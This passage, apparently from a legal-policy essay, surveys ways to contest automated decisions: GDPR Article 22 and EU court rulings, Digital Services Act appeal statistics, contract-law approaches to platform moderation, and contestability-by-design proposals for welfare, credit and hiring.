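The audits add the most, since they do not depend on Jane having a reason to complain. But Nahmias and Perel do not settle who would conduct them or what standard the auditors would apply. An auditor who checks only whether a filter follows the published policy will miss a bad policy, so public comment has to catch it. Neither measure would necessarily restore a particular post. The EU's Digital Services Act has since required the largest platforms to carry out risk assessments, although Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, notes that the act sets the standards for them only in general terms.

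Contract law offers a way to contest moderation without a public filter or a regulator. In *Social Media as Contractual Networks* (2022), Elkin-Koren, De Gregorio and Perel pointed out that removals and suspensions raise questions of private law as well as free speech, because they can cut off the livelihood of small businesses. A contractual network is a set of separate agreements that depend on one another, as in a franchise. If a court saw social media this way, it could look beyond the platform's agreement with one user and consider others whose dealings relied on the account.

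This gives users a check on the platform's own rules, which separation of functions does not address. It also avoids the state-action problem, since a user can sue a private company for breach of contract without showing that it acted for the government. Goanta (2023) criticized some of the proposal's implications and put more emphasis on social media as a place where people sell things and earn money from content. *A Contractual Approach to Social Media Governance* (Mills, 2024) has since developed legal arguments that courts and litigators could use when platforms breach their contractual duties.

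But the platform still writes the contract. YouTube's terms, as Nahmias and Perel quoted them, allowed it to remove material that broke its rules "without prior notice and at its sole discretion". A court would have to read limits into such a clause before a user could win. A shop that has lost its customers might pay for that lawsuit, but Jane probably would not.

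## Legal rights to contest automated decisions and other designs for contestability

When Colorado automated its welfare system in 2004, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the software. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that the law did not contain. Danielle Citron, a US law professor, used the case in *Technological Due Process* (2008) to argue that automation had merged deciding individual cases with making rules, which American law treats separately. An agency must give a person notice and a hearing when it decides their case, and it must usually publish a rule and invite comment when it makes one. Colorado's programmers had in effect made new rules without either safeguard.

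Citron proposed remedies for both failures. Systems would keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that people could learn why they had lost their benefits. Hearing officers would have to explain how much they relied on the computer, because people tend to trust its answers too much. Agencies would publish their code, test it, and avoid automating policies that call for discretion.

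In *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* (2016), Tal Zarsky, a law professor at Haifa, distinguished automation from opacity. A decision process can have either feature or both, and each can make it less efficient or less fair. The distinction helps in judging remedies. An explanation reduces opacity but leaves the decision automated, and a human reviewer may know no more about the model than the person complaining.

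Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that Americans need an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to audits and other oversight of whole systems. An audit can show that a lending model is accurate on average without correcting an error in one applicant's case. They compared procedures by whether the law sets detailed rules or broad standards, and by whether it also sets the grounds on which a challenger should win. US copyright law has a detailed counter-notice procedure, but its record suggests that detail alone does not make a remedy usable. Europe's general right to contest automated decisions has too little detail, leaving companies to work out most of the procedure.

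### Who may contest

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and "contest the decision". A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

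The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to leave an easy way around it. A credit agency could calculate a score by computer, and a bank employee could then refuse a loan because of it. The agency could say it had made no decision, while the bank could say its employee had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice closed much of this gap in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the protection applies even if the person hasn't objected. How strongly a lender must rely on a score remains open to argument.

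Article 22 fits content moderation less well. Losing an account that supports a business could be a "similarly significant" effect, but losing one post often would not be. Readers who never see the post have no claim under the article.

Article 22's original wording was still in force in December 2026, but the European Commission had proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The new wording would state when companies may make solely automated decisions. It would also specify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made the decision, which would weaken an obvious objection for a refused applicant. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticized the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

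National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reported that their May draft restored the "right not to be subject" wording and moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding in itself. Barczentewicz, whose institute had lobbied for the reform, regretted the move to a recital. The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), kept the right to contest. The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament also agrees a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*,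 expected in February 2027.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives broader rights to contest decisions by online platforms. Users can challenge a removal, a suspension or a reduction in visibility, whether a person or a machine decided it. Someone who reported a post can also challenge the platform's refusal to act, and users can authorize an organization to complain for them. But readers who have only lost the chance to see a post still cannot appeal.

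Some people would extend the right to contest further. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) read all 116 published submissions on an Australian government paper that proposed contestability as a principle of AI ethics. They coded the relevant passages of the 65 that mentioned appeals, redress or similar terms. Several submissions supported class actions, because an AI system may harm people as members of a group. Victoria's information commissioner would let people contest a system that might affect them in the future. The sample came mostly from universities and companies, so it shows the range of expert opinion better than the wishes of people subject to automated decisions.

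### What may be contested

The Australian paper proposed that people be able to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. Many submitters wanted to add its design, training data and decision rules, though they noted that these would be hard for an individual to challenge. European law starts from the individual decision, but to dispute it, a person needs to know something about how the system reached it.

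The EU Court of Justice addressed this in Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into that result. It might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the outcome, such as whether a higher income would have secured the contract, but handing over a complex formula would not be. If the credit agency claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

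An explanation of the decision makes the right to contest much more useful, particularly when the data are wrong. A customer who learns that an unpaid debt caused the refusal can show that the debt belongs to someone else. An explanation helps less when the rule itself is bad. It might show that living in a certain district lowers a score, but not how many other people lost contracts for that reason or whether the district predicts unpaid bills at all.

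Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a significant decision, but it gives no right to have the decision changed. Lawmakers have postponed until December 2027 most duties for the high-risk uses the act lists.

The DSA requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons that sets out the facts, identifies the law or platform rule involved, discloses any use of automation and explains how to appeal. A user in Manny Marotta's position could therefore learn whether software had removed the post and under which rule, but an appeal would still concern only that post.

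In *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020), the Italian legal philosopher Claudio Sarra considered what "contest" must mean in Article 22. The article lists contesting a decision separately from obtaining human intervention and expressing a view, so Sarra took it to involve more than either. On his reading, contesting a decision means answering the arguments for it with arguments against it. A company must therefore offer grounds that someone can dispute, and a list of influential variables may not qualify. An applicant who is told "your income is too low to cover the payments" can rebut that claim, but "your income was the main factor" only describes a calculation.

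Freedman and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. A language model produces arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combines these strengths into a final score. In one formula, the claim starts with a score *b*, its support has strength *s* and the opposition has strength *a*. If *s* is greater than *a*, the final score is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*). Otherwise it is *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*).

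Suppose the claim that an applicant can repay a loan starts with a score of 0.5. A steady job supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and an unpaid debt opposes it with a strength of 0.8. The score falls to 0.4, and a lender that requires 0.5 refuses the loan. If the applicant proves that the debt belongs to someone with the same name, its strength drops to 0 and the score rises to 0.8. The applicant can see exactly how the correction changed the score. However, the language model still chooses the original strengths, and that step is harder to inspect than the formula. Freedman and colleagues tested their method on checking factual claims, which is much easier to score than lending.

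Other designs move the dispute to an earlier stage. Marco Almada's "contestability by design", proposed in 2019, would involve a representative group of affected people while developers build the system. The group could identify risks early, which should leave fewer decisions to contest. The finished system would also have to give people information about a decision and a way to reach a human. The idea is sensible, but how well it protects people depends on who joins the group and whether developers must listen to it. A company could consult a few customers and then cite their involvement to defend a poor system.

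Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who also works in computer science, proposed "agonistic machine learning" in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019). Developers choose which data represent a person, what the model should predict and how to measure success. They could reasonably have made each choice differently, so Hildebrandt wanted the people affected to help test and dispute those choices. A lender's model might treat a gap in employment as a sign of risk, while a competing model might treat it as parental leave. Comparing the two would show that the lender's interpretation was not the only one the data allowed.

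Hildebrandt's design is the closest in spirit to contesting algorithms, since both use disagreement to expose value judgments inside a model. Hildebrandt would have people argue over how to build a system and whether to use it. Elkin-Koren's public AI system would keep challenging a platform's filter after launch, one removal at a time. Hildebrandt's approach lets people question the system's purpose, but it doesn't give them a way to contest individual removals once the system is in use.

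Alfrink and colleagues combined many of these ideas in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), a framework drawn from a review of the literature. It lists five features of a contestable system:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behavior;
- interactive control over decisions;
- explanations;
- a way to request human review;
- tools that let affected people and outsiders scrutinize the system.

The framework adds six practices for developers, including quality checks after launch and oversight by third parties. It can help identify what a system lacks, but it does not settle what should happen when a reviewer, an auditor and the company disagree. An organization could therefore adopt every feature and still keep the final say.

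### Who answers

Most of the Australian submissions assumed that AI decisions need the same kinds of review as human ones. The organization would reconsider its own decision, and a regulator, ombudsman or court could then review it. Many wanted a human reviewer, although National Australia Bank warned that a human remaking a decision could introduce bias and inconsistency. Only a couple considered having another AI system do the review. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, raised the concern that an algorithmic review might reach the same decision.

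Under the DSA, a platform above a certain size must accept free complaints for at least six months after a decision, and it may not resolve them by automated means alone. A dissatisfied user can then go to a certified outside body, usually free or for a small fee. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision, and the user can still go to court.

People use the internal procedure far more than they ever used the copyright counter-notice. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard counted 45.3 million decided complaints for the second half of 2025 in the reports of very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. The platforms wholly or partly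 reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of these cases (39.1%).

The share of all decisions that users appeal is harder to establish. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci found that eight large social media platforms reported 353 million moderation decisions to the EU's database of statements of reasons in the database's first 100 days. At that pace, they would have made about 2.6 billion decisions in two years, and 165 million appeals would be roughly 6% of that. The true share is probably lower because the appeals also cover other platforms, but it could be higher if the eight platforms have since moderated less.

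These figures count against one version of the Haifa argument. Elkin-Koren and Perel had good evidence that the counter-notice was too burdensome for ordinary users, but platforms have restored tens of millions of posts and accounts after users complained through a free form. The number of complaints is also not obviously too large for people to handle. If each of the 45.3 million took two minutes, about 1,700 full-time reviewers could decide them all in six months. Two minutes may be enough to recognize that a post was a joke, but not to judge a difficult fair use claim.

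The stronger version of the argument, that individual appeals cannot govern the rules a platform applies, still holds. A reversal restores one user's post but does not necessarily change the filter that removed it. The latest reversal rate is higher than the two-year average, though one might expect it to fall if platforms were learning from their mistakes. This is only a hint, because Maynard's figure includes partial reversals and the European Commission notes that platforms' earlier reports varied widely in format and categories. A better filter could also raise the rate if it eliminated the clear violations that users used to appeal unsuccessfully.

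A 39% reversal rate covers only appealed decisions, so platforms' error rate across all decisions may be different. Suppose a platform removes one million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals and the platform correctly reverses 20,000. The error rate among appealed cases is 40%. With these same appeal figures, the overall error rate would be about 3% if 1% of the other 950,000 removals were mistakes, and about 31% if 30% of them were.

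Which of these is closer to the truth depends on who appeals. People with a good case have more reason to try, which would make appealed decisions wrong more often than average. But many people with a good case never appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some who didn't appeal didn't know how, and others expected no reply. To measure the overall error rate, independent reviewers would need a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed. They would also need a random sample of posts left up to find what the filter had missed.

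These figures rely on platforms to judge their own mistakes, so outside bodies provide an important check. However, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases, compared with 165 million internal appeals. They also depend on what platforms send them. Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, that in the vast majority of account suspension cases the platforms could not or would not supply the content it needed for an independent review.

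The same body has begun to find patterns that suggest platforms are applying their policies badly. Individual disputes can therefore contribute modestly to public contestation, because a series of similar cases can reveal a fault that no single user could prove. This works better for finding errors in how a policy is applied than for challenging the policy itself, and it depends on users bringing cases.

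Many users seem to want to argue about the policy too. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran an online experiment on Facebook moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals made people see an automated decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, but also to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. The experiment measured attitudes, so it does not show that appeals fail to correct errors. It does suggest that people use a complaint form meant for one decision to raise objections that the process cannot resolve.

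### Credit, welfare and hiring

Contesting algorithms would address some of those broader objections by changing when a challenge happens and who has to start it.

| | GDPR Article 22 | Digital Services Act appeals | Contesting algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the challenge | The person affected | The user, or someone who reported the content | Nobody has to, because every proposed removal goes through the check |
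| What it covers | One significant automated decision | One moderation decision | Each removal, and patterns of disagreement across removals |
| Who answers | The company | The company, then an outside body | A public AI system, then a scoring rule or a human |
| When | After the decision | Usually after it takes effect | Before the removal takes effect |

Elkin-Koren and Perel designed both this check and separation of functions for online speech. A person refused a loan, a benefit or a job usually has more at stake, and a stronger reason to complain, than someone whose online post is removed.

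Welfare is probably the best candidate for borrowing the design. The Supreme Court held in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits, so American law already accepts that some decisions should wait. Eligibility rules are also often definite enough to program. A separate system built directly from the statute might have produced a different result every time Colorado's software applied the false income limit to a cancer patient. A cluster of these differences would have pointed to the bad rule long before individual hearings did, unless the second system's programmers had misread the law in the same way. The state would have had to keep paying some ineligible people during the review, but it could limit that cost by setting a short deadline.

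The checker would be harder to use for credit decisions, because postponing a refusal doesn't give the applicant a loan in the way that postponing a removal keeps a post online. It would also have trouble learning which refusals were wrong, because lenders never find out whether the people they turned away would have repaid. It would need sensitive financial records, whereas a content checker works mainly with material that someone wanted to publish. A regulator could still run a second model on anonymized applications to look for groups that a lender treats unusually badly. An individual applicant would get more from the explanation required by the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment and a way to correct the record.

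Places are limited in hiring, so moving one applicant onto a shortlist may push someone else off it, whereas a platform can restore one video without removing another. A check before rejections go out could catch a faulty filter while the job is still open. Once the job is filled, compensation may be the only practical remedy, and the amount the employer owes cannot be determined by a second score.

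Lyons and colleagues describe a case in which people needed both kinds of contestation. Houston's school district used a statistical system to rate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The company behind it treated the method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their own scores. Twelve teachers and their union sued, arguing that this denied them due process, and in 2017 a federal judge let that claim proceed. An independent model might have shown that the ratings were unreliable across the district, but each dismissed teacher would also have needed the data behind their own score and a hearing before someone who could reinstate them.
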